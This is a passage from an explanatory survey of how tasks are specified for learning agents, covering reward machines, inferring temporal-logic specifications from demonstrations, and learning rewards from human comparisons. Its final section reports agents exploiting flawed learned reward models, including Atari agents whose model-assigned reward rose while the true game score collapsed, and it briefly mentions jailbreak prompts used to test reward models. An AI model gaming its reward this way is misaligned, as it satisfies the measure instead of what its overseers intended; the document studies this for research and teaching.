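Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. They chose this restriction because common algorithms produce such policies, but it affects the results. Suppose one corridor robot tosses a coin at the start to choose a side and keeps to it for the whole run, while another tosses a coin at every step. At any step, both are equally likely to be on either side in either corridor, so their occupancy measures are identical, with 2.5 for each of the four combinations. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side as in the previous step gives the first robot a total of 9 and the second 4.5.

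The first robot has to remember its coin toss, so its policy isn't stationary. If policies with memory are allowed, a ranking of occupancy measures can no longer express everything that a reward machine can, although it is far above reward machines in the diagram. Every proof that a language can't express something still holds for these policies. Some proofs that one language is at least as expressive as another fail for them, and Subramani and colleagues leave several of those comparisons open.

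Other results rely on functions that nobody could use in practice. Subramani and colleagues prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce any averaged run score, if people may apply any function to each run's total before averaging. The proof encodes the whole run in the total. For example, the kitchen robot could earn 1 for staying at the dock, 2 for going to the kitchen, 3 for staying there and 4 for going back, with a discount factor of 0.1. Going to the kitchen and staying earns 2.333…, and shuttling earns 2.4242…, so the digits record every step. The function can then map each total to any score. But a standard 64-bit number holds only about 16 decimal digits, so a computer couldn't distinguish two runs that first differ at step 20.

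The multi-objective results can require as many rewards as there are combinations of state, action and next state. A grid with 108 squares and four moves has 108 × 4 × 108 = 46,656 of them. Even if every move has only one possible outcome, 432 remain. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with a limit on the number of rewards, limited numerical precision, or only continuous functions. Languages that are now equally expressive would probably differ under these restrictions.

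The diagram also doesn't show how often a limitation matters, since a language counts as limited if it can't express even a single unusual ordering.

### Expressivity and tractability

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the languages at the top of the diagram is tractable to optimise in general, but they don't test this. The language of all policy orderings allows arbitrary rankings, in which one policy's position gives no information about any other's. An agent could therefore do little better than try every policy, and the grid with 108 squares and four moves has about 10⁶⁵ deterministic ones.

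However, the same language also contains every Markov goal, and agents can often learn those efficiently, so the difficulty depends on the particular goal as well as the language. Restricting a language can also make it usable. Researchers already work on convex reinforcement learning, which scores occupancy measures but limits the shape of the scoring function. Judging a nursing robot by the average benefit to the worst-off ward fits within that limit, so agents can be trained on some goals that Markov rewards cannot express.

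In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics to separate a goal's syntax, or form, from its semantics, or meaning. A comparison of languages can easily confuse the two. In reinforcement learning, the form of a goal is a set of rewards and a rule for adding them up, and its meaning is the resulting preference between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank the policies in the same way.

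Goals with the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to pursue. Reward shaping, for example, adds rewards for progress so that an agent gets feedback sooner. Suppose someone gives the kitchen robot an extra 1.8 each time it enters the kitchen. Staying there now earns 11.8 in total, but shuttling earns about 14.7, so the best policy has changed. To prevent this, they must also subtract 2 each time the robot leaves the kitchen and 0.2 for each step it stays there. The additions then cancel out over any run, so the totals return to 10, 5.26 and 0 and the goal keeps its meaning, but the robot still gets a larger reward for its first useful move.

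Expressivity concerns only meaning, and Abel and Ho call it "just one kind of question" to ask about a goal language. They argue that Markov rewards are popular largely because their form suits dynamic programming. Their table of goal languages rates both what each language can express and what its form makes easy. It lists lexicographic goals as more expressive than Markov rewards but unsuited to dynamic programming. Satisficing goals ask for a result that is good enough, as the owner of the robot with two doors does. The table lists their computational advantages as unknown.

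The ratings are coarse, and one of them conflicts with the proofs. Abel and Ho rate average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but each can express policy orderings that the other can't. For example, a Markov reward can favour the drier of a robot's two routes to a charger, but an average over an unlimited run can't, because it ignores everything that happened before the robot arrived.

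Abel and Ho also ask how easily goals combine. They imagine a rat that knows the best path to a large cheese via a small blue one, and the best path via a small pink one. If it averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new path. A language with a simple way to write "and" makes that easier, even if it can't state any more goals. LTL has a symbol for "and". Adding two reward functions expresses a trade-off instead, in which enough of one cheese can make up for missing the other.

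## Inferring a task from a few demonstrations

People can often show a task more easily than they can write it down. A robot watching them must then infer the task from a few unscored demonstrations. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot infer a specification that each demonstration either satisfies or violates.

In one example, a robot on a grid of coloured tiles has to reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, without touching red tiles, which are lava. Blue tiles are water, and a robot that gets wet must visit a brown tile to dry off before it recharges.

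### Why a yes-or-no task

The usual approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. That reward is normally Markov, so the state has to include any information about the past that the task depends on, such as whether the robot is wet, but a learner that doesn't yet know the task can't tell what information that is.

Learned rewards are also hard to combine. Suppose a robot has learned one reward that gives 1 for recharging and another that gives a penalty of 0.5 for recharging while wet. The robot is wet and next to a charger, and drying off first would take ten more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, recharging at once yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while drying off first yields 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the robot recharges wet. With a penalty of 1 instead, recharging wet would yield 0 and the robot would dry off first. On its own, the second reward ranks all policies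 the same way with either penalty, so the rule against recharging while wet doesn't determine which penalty to use.

Joining two specifications with "and" avoids this problem, because a run then scores 1 only if it satisfies both, however the robot learned them. But someone has to check that such a run exists. If none does, every run scores 0, so the robot isn't rewarded even for avoiding lava.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show that a learned reward can fail after a small change to the grid. They inferred a reward for recharging without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, it led the robot safely to a charger, but when they removed one charger, the same reward led the robot through lava. A different discount factor would have prevented this, but someone would have had to notice the problem and choose one. This is a single constructed case, so it doesn't show how often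 learned rewards fail.

A yes-or-no task can't express "run as fast as possible", but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that "win the race" often has the same effect. If every step carries some risk of losing, a robot that maximises its chance of winning will hurry.

### Scoring the candidates

The learner starts with a set of candidate specifications and calculates how probable the demonstrations would be if the person had been attempting each one. This requires a model of how the person behaves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the person succeeds with some probability p and that, given that rate, behaviour is as random as possible, which avoids any further assumptions.

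Let q be the probability that a robot choosing its actions at random would satisfy the candidate, and let P₀(run) be the probability that such a robot would produce a particular run. The probability of a demonstration is then:

P₀(run) × p/q, if the run satisfies the candidate

P₀(run) × (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it does not

P₀(run) is the same for every candidate, so the learner can ignore it. If k out of n demonstrations satisfy a candidate, its score is:

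(p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The learner doesn't know p, so it uses k/n as an estimate.

Dividing by q corrects for loose specifications. Every demonstration and every random run satisfies "do anything", so p and q are both 1 and the score stays at 1 however many demonstrations there are.

Suppose there are two candidates. The loose one is "never touch lava", which random behaviour satisfies 80% of the time. The strict one is "never touch lava, and reach a charger", which random behaviour satisfies 10% of the time. A person gives three demonstrations, none of which touches lava. Two reach a charger, but in the third the wind blows the robot off course and it runs out of time. The scores are:

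Loose: (1/0.8)³ ≈ 1.95

Strict: (0.667/0.1)² × (0.333/0.9) ≈ 16.5

If the two candidates were equally plausible beforehand, the strict one now has a probability of about 89%, although one demonstration violates it. The loose one would have won three to two on a simple count of satisfied demonstrations. If only one demonstration had reached a charger, the strict candidate would have scored 1.83 and narrowly lost.

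The formula needs one more rule because it gives a candidate and its opposite the same score. The opposite of the strict candidate is "touch lava or miss the charger". Random behaviour satisfies it 90% of the time, and the demonstrations satisfy it a third of the time. It also scores 16.5, because the demonstrations differ from random behaviour by just as much. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore reject any candidate that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random behaviour would.

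The score can also favour specifications that are too tight. If random behaviour satisfied the candidate "produce exactly one of these three runs" once in a million attempts, the candidate's score would be (10⁶)³ = 10¹⁸. This candidate memorises the demonstrations, just as the program in the first section memorises its ten examples. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the candidate set has to exclude such specifications.

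### Finding the drying rule

In the experiment, the robot started with the rules that it had to recharge and avoid lava, but not the rule that it had to dry off. A person gave it five demonstrations. There were 930 candidate specifications, each combining the known rules with one extra formula built from the four colours and operators such as "at least once in the past" and "since". Some were odd, such as "be wet before entering lava".

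The highest-scoring formula was exactly the missing rule, which required that whenever the robot is at a charger after having been in water, it has not been in water since it last visited a drying tile. The robot could then use "and" to join this rule to its existing specification, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues confirmed that the robot could satisfy both.

The search took about 95 seconds. Calculating q is the slow part, but the program did it for only 172 candidates. If one candidate allows every run that another allows, and the demonstrations satisfy both equally often, the tighter one always scores at least as high, so the program can skip the looser one.

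The result shows that the method can work, but the experiment covered only one rule on one grid, and the candidate set included the right answer. It also did not test a reward learner on the combined task.

Another flaw is that the model of the person raises the probability of a successful run equally whether success came from a good action or a lucky gust of wind, as if the person could control the wind. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model in which the person can't foresee chance events. They also found a way to do the calculation in time polynomial in the length of a run, instead of the exponential time a naive version takes.

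### Searching without a list

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a list of candidates. Its method, DISS, searches among all deterministic finite automata over the tile colours. Such an automaton works like a reward machine, except that it only accepts or rejects the run at the end. There are infinitely many of these automata, so DISS can't score each one. Instead, it alternates between guessing an automaton and guessing which runs the person would call successes or failures.

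DISS starts with no labelled runs and proposes a small automaton, such as "avoid lava and reach a charger". A planner then predicts how a person with that task would probably act. In one demonstration, the robot slips into water and goes out of its way to visit a drying tile. The detour is surprising under the proposed task, because going straight from the water to the charger would also have succeeded. DISS therefore labels the direct run as a failure. The next automaton must reject that run, and one of the simplest that does so requires the robot to dry off before reaching the charger. DISS then repeats the process with the new automaton.

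Each automaton's score is the length of its description plus the surprise of the demonstrations, which is the negative logarithm of their probability. Lower scores are better. If the detour has a probability of 0.05 under the first automaton and 0.9 under the second, its surprise falls from 3.0 to 0.1, so the second automaton scores better if its description is less than 2.9 units longer. Penalising length also discourages memorising, because an automaton that lists individual runs has a long description. To avoid getting stuck, DISS sometimes accepts a worse automaton, and every ten rounds it returns to a good earlier one.

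The two tests used an 8 × 8 grid in which the wind pushed the robot down on one move in 32. In the first, DISS received two complete demonstrations and no other information. In the second, it received one unfinished demonstration and the rules about lava and recharging. The researchers compared DISS with a method that tried automata in order of size and with a version of DISS that chose at random where to depart from the demonstrations. DISS found more probable automata in fewer rounds in both tests, and it needed fewer than six rounds in the second.

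The paper's claim that DISS "efficiently identifies a task from only one or two expert demonstrations" is slightly too strong. The automata DISS found included the drying rule, but they differed from the true automaton on other sequences, largely because those differences hardly affected behaviour on this grid within the 15 steps the planner considered. In a later version of the test, DISS on its own didn't match the true automaton's score within the allowed number of rounds.

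### Setting the table

A different group started with temporal logic formulas. They introduced Bayesian specification inference in 2018, and *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes an extended version. Every formula joins three kinds of clause with "and": conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the demonstrator must eventually complete, and pairs of subtasks that must happen in a given order.

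The method gives each formula a prior probability, meaning its probability before any demonstrations. Each possible condition and subtask enters the formula with probability 0.8. The researchers tried three priors for the order of the subtasks. One puts them all in a single sequence, another divides them into separate sequences, and the third arranges them in branching trees.

This method also favours stricter formulas, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. Each clause in a formula doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula. If ten demonstrations satisfy both a three-clause formula and a five-clause formula, they favour the longer one by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. A demonstration that violates a formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it. In simulated tests, a version without the doubling gave more probability to simple formulas that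 specified little of the task.

For a real task, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and the eight items. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and put out the items needed for the meal. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. With the prior that used separate sequences, the correct formula was among the five most probable however many demonstrations the method received.

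With the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra rule, that the fork goes before the spoon. The demonstrators usually followed this order, but the task did not require it. Only four demonstrations broke the rule. Each of them canceled the support of four that followed it, which left the support of the other 51.

Shah and colleagues give the accuracy as over 90% in their abstract and up to 90% in their conclusion. They measure it by dividing the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share by the number that appear in either. The true table-setting formula has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the items and three for the order, since the large plate must also precede the bowl. Adding the fork rule gives 12/13 and leaving out the centrepiece rule would give 11/12, both about 92%, so the measure scores a needless restriction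 about the same as a missing safety rule.

The method can also learn from failures. The researchers simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged whether each one achieved three objectives. On exercises held back from training, the method's weighted F1 scores were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, but they were a weak comparison because they had only learned to predict the most common outcome. When the method learned from all 24 exercises, its formula for "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft" also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons. They usually did so when the objective was met, but the objective didn't require it.

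### When the right task is not a candidate

All these methods return the best candidate they find, even if none is correct. Shah and colleagues tested one task in which three stops had a fixed order and two others could come at any time. Their single-sequence prior can't represent this ordering, so they left the prior out of that test, which they could do only because they already knew the task.

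A larger set of candidates helps, but it also adds wrong ones that fit the demonstrations. A description in words can narrow the choice again. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) give a language model a description of the task and ask it whether particular runs are acceptable. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure", and DISS supplies further labels from the demonstrations. They tested this on the drying task with two demonstrations, sometimes leaving the drying rule out of the description. The combined method often matched the true automaton's score, which DISS alone did not. It did best when the model could answer "unsure", because the model made up answers without that option.

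Even with a complete description, the method needed 5 to 15 rounds of DISS to find a good automaton. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is long out of date, so a current model might depend less on demonstrations.

### Who supplies the symbols

Like most reward machines, these methods need someone to supply the symbols and a labelling function, and Shah and colleagues explicitly assume both. If nobody had defined a symbol for drying tiles, no formula or automaton could have expressed the drying rule.

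Some recent research tries to learn the symbols too. *LATMOS* (2025) criticises temporal logic and automaton models for relying on handcrafted propositions and task states, and instead learns a model of the task from sequences of observations. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) uses pretrained vision-language models to learn a symbolic model of the world, and *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) belongs to the same line of research. Learning the symbols adds uncertainty about what they mean, since a symbol that picks out brown tiles in training might refer to drying or only to the colour.

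Other systems start from instructions. *LTLCodeGen* (2025) uses a language model to translate an instruction into a temporal logic formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that also connects descriptions in the instruction to places and objects around the robot, without a fixed vocabulary. The system's plans are guaranteed to be correct only if the translation, those connections and the model of the robot's actions are correct.

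### What nobody demonstrated

Demonstrations show what a person did, but a specification must also define what is forbidden. The methods above partly fill this gap by treating a missed opportunity as evidence. If a robot passes up an easy route to the charger to dry off first, that is a reason to think the easy route was forbidden. But this works only if the forbidden option was available and tempting. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out in the DISS paper, a learner can't discover from a grid without lava that it must avoid lava.

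Labels for runs that nobody demonstrated can help identify the task. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) keep every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. Their program finds a run that one of these formulas accepts and another rejects, then presents it to a teacher. Whether the teacher labels the run acceptable or unacceptable, the label eliminates at least one formula. For example, a robot may be required to deliver each object before picking up the next. The program presents a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. A demonstrator would have no reason to produce that run, but a teacher can easily reject it.

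The program can also use hints. Given the hint that a pickup requires a later delivery, it needed 16 labelled runs to find the right formula instead of 20. Across 36 target formulas, the program succeeded every time when it compared all the remaining candidates. It used about 16 labels on average when any sequence of events was possible and about 12 in simulated environments. Wrong hints did no harm when they only changed the order in which the program compared formulas. When they restricted the search, success fell from 100 runs out of 100 to 74 with one kind of hint and 58 with another.

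The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. Roy and Huang also assumed that the size of the formula was known to within one symbol, so the right answer was always among the candidates. They have not yet tested the method with people. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment were bad at judging whole formulas. Judging one run is probably easier, but people will still mislabel some runs.

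Questions about runs that are possible in one environment also can't reveal rules that matter only in other environments. In a taxi simulation, the program couldn't distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then deliver them", because the taxi could never deliver someone it hadn't picked up. The two formulas would differ if a passenger could already be on board at the start.

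## Learning a reward from human comparisons

In reward learning, designers choose the specification language before learning starts. The specification will be a reward function, usually a neural network that takes in some behaviour and outputs a number. The machine then has to learn the right number for each behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from people who compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better.

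### Teaching a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or describe with a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper.

The method runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its rewards come from a network called the reward model. In the second, a person watches pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The third process adjusts the reward model to fit these answers.

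To fit the answers, the method needs a formula that links rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two clips, then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The predicted choice depends only on the gap R(A) − R(B). With a gap of 0, the person chooses each clip half the time. With a gap of 1 they choose A 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

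After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. After 800 comparisons, a simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by watching, because these tasks had no score.

They therefore also tried tasks that did have a score, which they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

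The people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated costs of about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently.

### From clips to whole answers

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed this approach as a general way to make agents do what their users intend. Developers would train a reward model to represent what users want, and use reinforcement learning to train an agent to achieve it. The proposal assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks.

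Some results are too hard for an unaided person to judge. Leike and colleagues suggested that agents trained on simpler tasks could help the person evaluate them. If an agent has written a fantasy novel, for example, other agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues did not know whether the assisting agents' mistakes would accumulate, and set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

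Leike and colleagues also argued that a suitable reward must exist. One such reward is given every few steps if the agent's history so far is one in which it behaves as intended. This avoids the limits of Markov rewards because the reward can depend on the entire history. But the argument shows only that someone could write the reward down in principle. They point out that the network must also be able to represent that reward, learn it from a practical amount of feedback and apply it correctly to new situations.

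The method became best known for training language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* covers RLHF alongside robot control and reasoning models.

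Some later methods don't train a separate reward model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) explains that direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *SP3O* (2026) goes back to short segments of behaviour, estimates the difference in return between two segments from people's preferences, and uses that estimate to update the agent. These methods don't change the specification language much, because direct preference optimisation still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, and a difference in return makes sense only if each segment has a return.

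### What one number can record

The 2017 reward model gave a reward to each step based on what the agent observed and did (in Atari, on the last four frames), so it had the limits of a Markov reward. Suppose raters watch two-step clips of the corridor robot and always prefer the ones in which it keeps to the same side. As before, the rewards of the two consistent clips must add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent ones. If raters see every pairing equally often, the model fits their choices best by giving all four clips the same reward and predicting a 50% chance of either choice, even though the raters never disagree.

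Christiano and colleagues noted that a network with memory could base the reward on the whole sequence of observations. Similarly, the reward model of a language model bases its score on the prompt and the complete response. It can reward a response for using either British or American spelling throughout, which is the corridor task in another form. The limits of Markov rewards no longer apply because the response is a complete run.

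The limits of averaging scores over runs still apply when the reward is learned from comparisons. Suppose users ask a language model to flip a coin, and the developer wants it to answer "heads" half the time. As with the guard robot and its two gates, no scores for the two answers can make an even mixture better on average than always giving whichever answer scores higher.

Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving away from the version it started from. If that version says "heads" 80% of the time, a slightly higher score for "tails" could bring "heads" down to 50%. But raters comparing one "heads" with one "tails" would judge them equally good, so "tails" would not get a higher score and the model would stay at 80%. Changing the specification language would not be enough to fix this, because a comparison of two single answers contains no information about how often each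 should appear.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

The Bradley-Terry formula adds a further restriction. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The formula gives 70% when the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. So the rewards must satisfy:

R(A) − R(B) = 0.85

R(B) − R(C) = 0.85

R(C) − R(A) = 0.85

The left sides add up to 0, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right sides add up to 2.55, so no three rewards satisfy all the equations. If raters see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. More data would not improve the fit. Even a full ranking of policies, the most expressive language in the earlier comparison, could not represent this pattern, because a ranking has no cycles.

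People don't have to be inconsistent to produce a cycle. Suppose there are three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | A | B | C |
| 33% | B | C | A |
| 33% | C | A | B |

Each group has a clear ranking, but across all groups 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 66% prefer C to A. If raters see every pair equally often, A gets a slightly higher reward than B or C because the group that ranks A first is slightly larger. A language model that maximises this reward would always answer A, although 66% of people prefer C to A.

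In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a similar example to argue for learning the comparisons themselves. Their preference model takes in two responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first, so it can represent a cycle of preferences. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy according to the preference model, rather than a policy that maximises a score. For the three groups above, the equilibrium policy gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%.

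This amounts to scoring each policy by its lowest win rate against any rival. A policy that always answers A wins only 34% of the time against C, while the mixture wins at least 50% of the time against every rival. The score is a minimum of several averages, as it is when a nursing robot is judged by the ward that does worst, so it can't be expressed as an average of scores for single responses.

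Munos and colleagues think the mixture better reflects the diversity of people, but someone who ranks A first still gets their last choice about a third of the time. If the model could identify each user's group, it could give everyone their first choice.

Munos and colleagues also tested the approach on summarising text, with another language model as the judge. The best Nash version beat an RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons, but another version narrowly lost. The researchers did not claim their method was better, because the two approaches used different learned models and they had not tuned the settings. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach beyond text to diffusion models.

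It is less clear how often real preferences form cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says only that cycles can occur, and Munos and colleagues write that researchers have long studied the question for individuals.

### Raters who disagree

Reward models can also give surprising results even when majority preferences contain no cycles. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but if raters see every pair equally often, B gets the highest reward.

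*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this by proving that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks each response by its average probability of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, which averages 55%. B beats A 45% of the time and C 95% of the time, which averages 70%, so the fit ranks B above A.

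B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers never chose this voting rule. The result also depends on which pairs raters see. If they rarely saw C, A would get the highest reward. Raters can also manipulate the result. If everyone in the 55% group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 42.5% and A would win.

A vote also doesn't record how much the outcome matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, find the information slightly annoying, and lose 1 unit each from hearing it. The other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant then brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns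 not to mention it.

If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and leaving out the grant would be right. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so no algorithm could use them to tell the cases apart. The problem is in the data, because a reward function could easily give a higher score for mentioning the grant. If the reward model knew each student's income, it could even give different scores for different students.

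Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. It includes the question that a rater was answering, as well as who the rater was. They studied a public dataset in which half of the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and the other half which was more harmless. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which ordinary response was more helpful:

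| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a cautious score from a range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their proposed alternative, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A helpful but harmful response gets a wide range, so judging it by the bottom of that range lowers its score. The range did not help when the researchers used its average instead. The model then preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them, so the effect on actual responses could differ.

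### Corrections, demonstrations and the off switch

People also reveal what they want in other ways, such as pushing a robot off a rug, showing it a route or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as evidence about one reward. In each case, they ask what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour.

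In a comparison, the options are the two clips. In a demonstration, they are all the runs the person could have shown. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which thus becomes a special case. In a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. For every kind of feedback, Jeon and colleagues use the same formula:

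P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A larger β describes a person who chooses the best option more reliably.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and it considers two possible rewards equally likely:

| Possible reward | Go round the rug | Stop | Cross the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
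| The owner cares about the rug | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| The owner doesn't care | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The owner pushes the robot onto the route round the rug. Suppose the only alternative was to let it cross. With β = 1, an owner who cares would push it with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't with probability 0.27. The robot's confidence that its owner cares rises from 50% to 78%. Later, it heads for the rug again and the owner switches it off. An owner who cares would do this with probability 0.73, and one who doesn't with probability 0.12, so the robot's confidence rises to 96%.

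The robot can even treat a reward written by its designer as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a final instruction. If the designer tested the reward only in certain environments, the robot can infer that the reward leads to good behaviour in those environments and remain uncertain about others.

All of this requires a correct model of how people choose. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the push and the switch-off, which assumes that the two are independent once the reward is known. If the owner switched the robot off because the phone rang, the robot would draw a false conclusion about rugs. The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. For example, a person may demonstrate a route across the rug only because the other route was blocked.

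Even simple praise is hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected, so the same behaviour could earn praise at one time and punishment at another. They warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

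Even if every rater judges by the same reward, follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and supplies unlimited comparisons, several rewards may still fit the data equally well. This is called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards each kind of data can distinguish.

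The kitchen robot's extra rewards for progress are an example. They cancel out over every complete run, so raters who compare only complete runs can't detect them. Missing them does no harm, because they leave the goal unchanged. Short clips can reveal them, because a clip of the robot entering the kitchen earns 2.8 with the extra rewards and 1 without them.

Other undetectable changes can cause harm when someone reuses the reward in a different environment. Suppose a robot learns in a building where the laboratory door is always locked. No clip can show it entering the laboratory, so a reward of 100 for entering fits the comparisons as well as a penalty of 100, and the learned value depends only on how the network generalises. That value has no effect while the door is locked, but it determines whether the robot goes in when the reward is reused in a building where the door is open.

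Demonstrations leave the reward even more uncertain. Suppose a step onto a wet board leads to the path half the time and into a puddle half the time. A reward of 1 for the path and −1 for the puddle has the same average as 0 for both, so the demonstrator would act the same way under either. If the robot moves to a place where the board always leads into the puddle, the step earns −1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, so the best action can differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, this kind of data can leave the action's reward in the new environment completely undetermined.

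Raters who make mistakes can provide more information than perfect ones. Suppose three results are worth 0, 1 and 10. Perfect raters would give the same answers if the values were 0, 1 and 1.5, so their answers can't show whether an even gamble between the best and worst results is better than the middle one. The gamble is worth 5 on average with the first set of values, which is more than the middle result's 1, but only 0.75 with the second. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula choose the better result more often when the gap in value is larger, so how often they choose it reveals the size of the gap.

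This works only if people make mistakes in exactly that way. If 70% of answers favour A, everyone may be slightly unsure, or 70% of people may be certain of A and 30% certain of B. A reward model trained only on the answers can't distinguish the two cases.

### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A reward model can score almost every behaviour correctly and still lead an agent to choose a bad one. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 behaviours. All but one are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The last is worth −10, but the model gives it a score of 2. An agent that tries ten behaviours at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 1% chance of choosing the bad one, while an agent that tries all 1,000 is certain to choose it.

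Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Pong, a simple tennis game. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned just part of the task. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues reported a clearer case from other Atari experiments. Researchers took a fully trained reward model, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward the model assigned to the agent kept rising, but the agent's actual game score collapsed.

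The language was probably not at fault in either case, since reward models of the same kind had worked on Atari games when people kept giving feedback. The data contained too few comparisons of the situations that the agents later reached, and strong optimisation led the agents to the resulting errors in the reward models. Giving feedback throughout training addresses both problems, because people can mark down each exploit as it appears, provided they recognise it. These experiments used games, where researchers could detect the problem from the true score, and they are too old to show how often current systems exploit their reward models.

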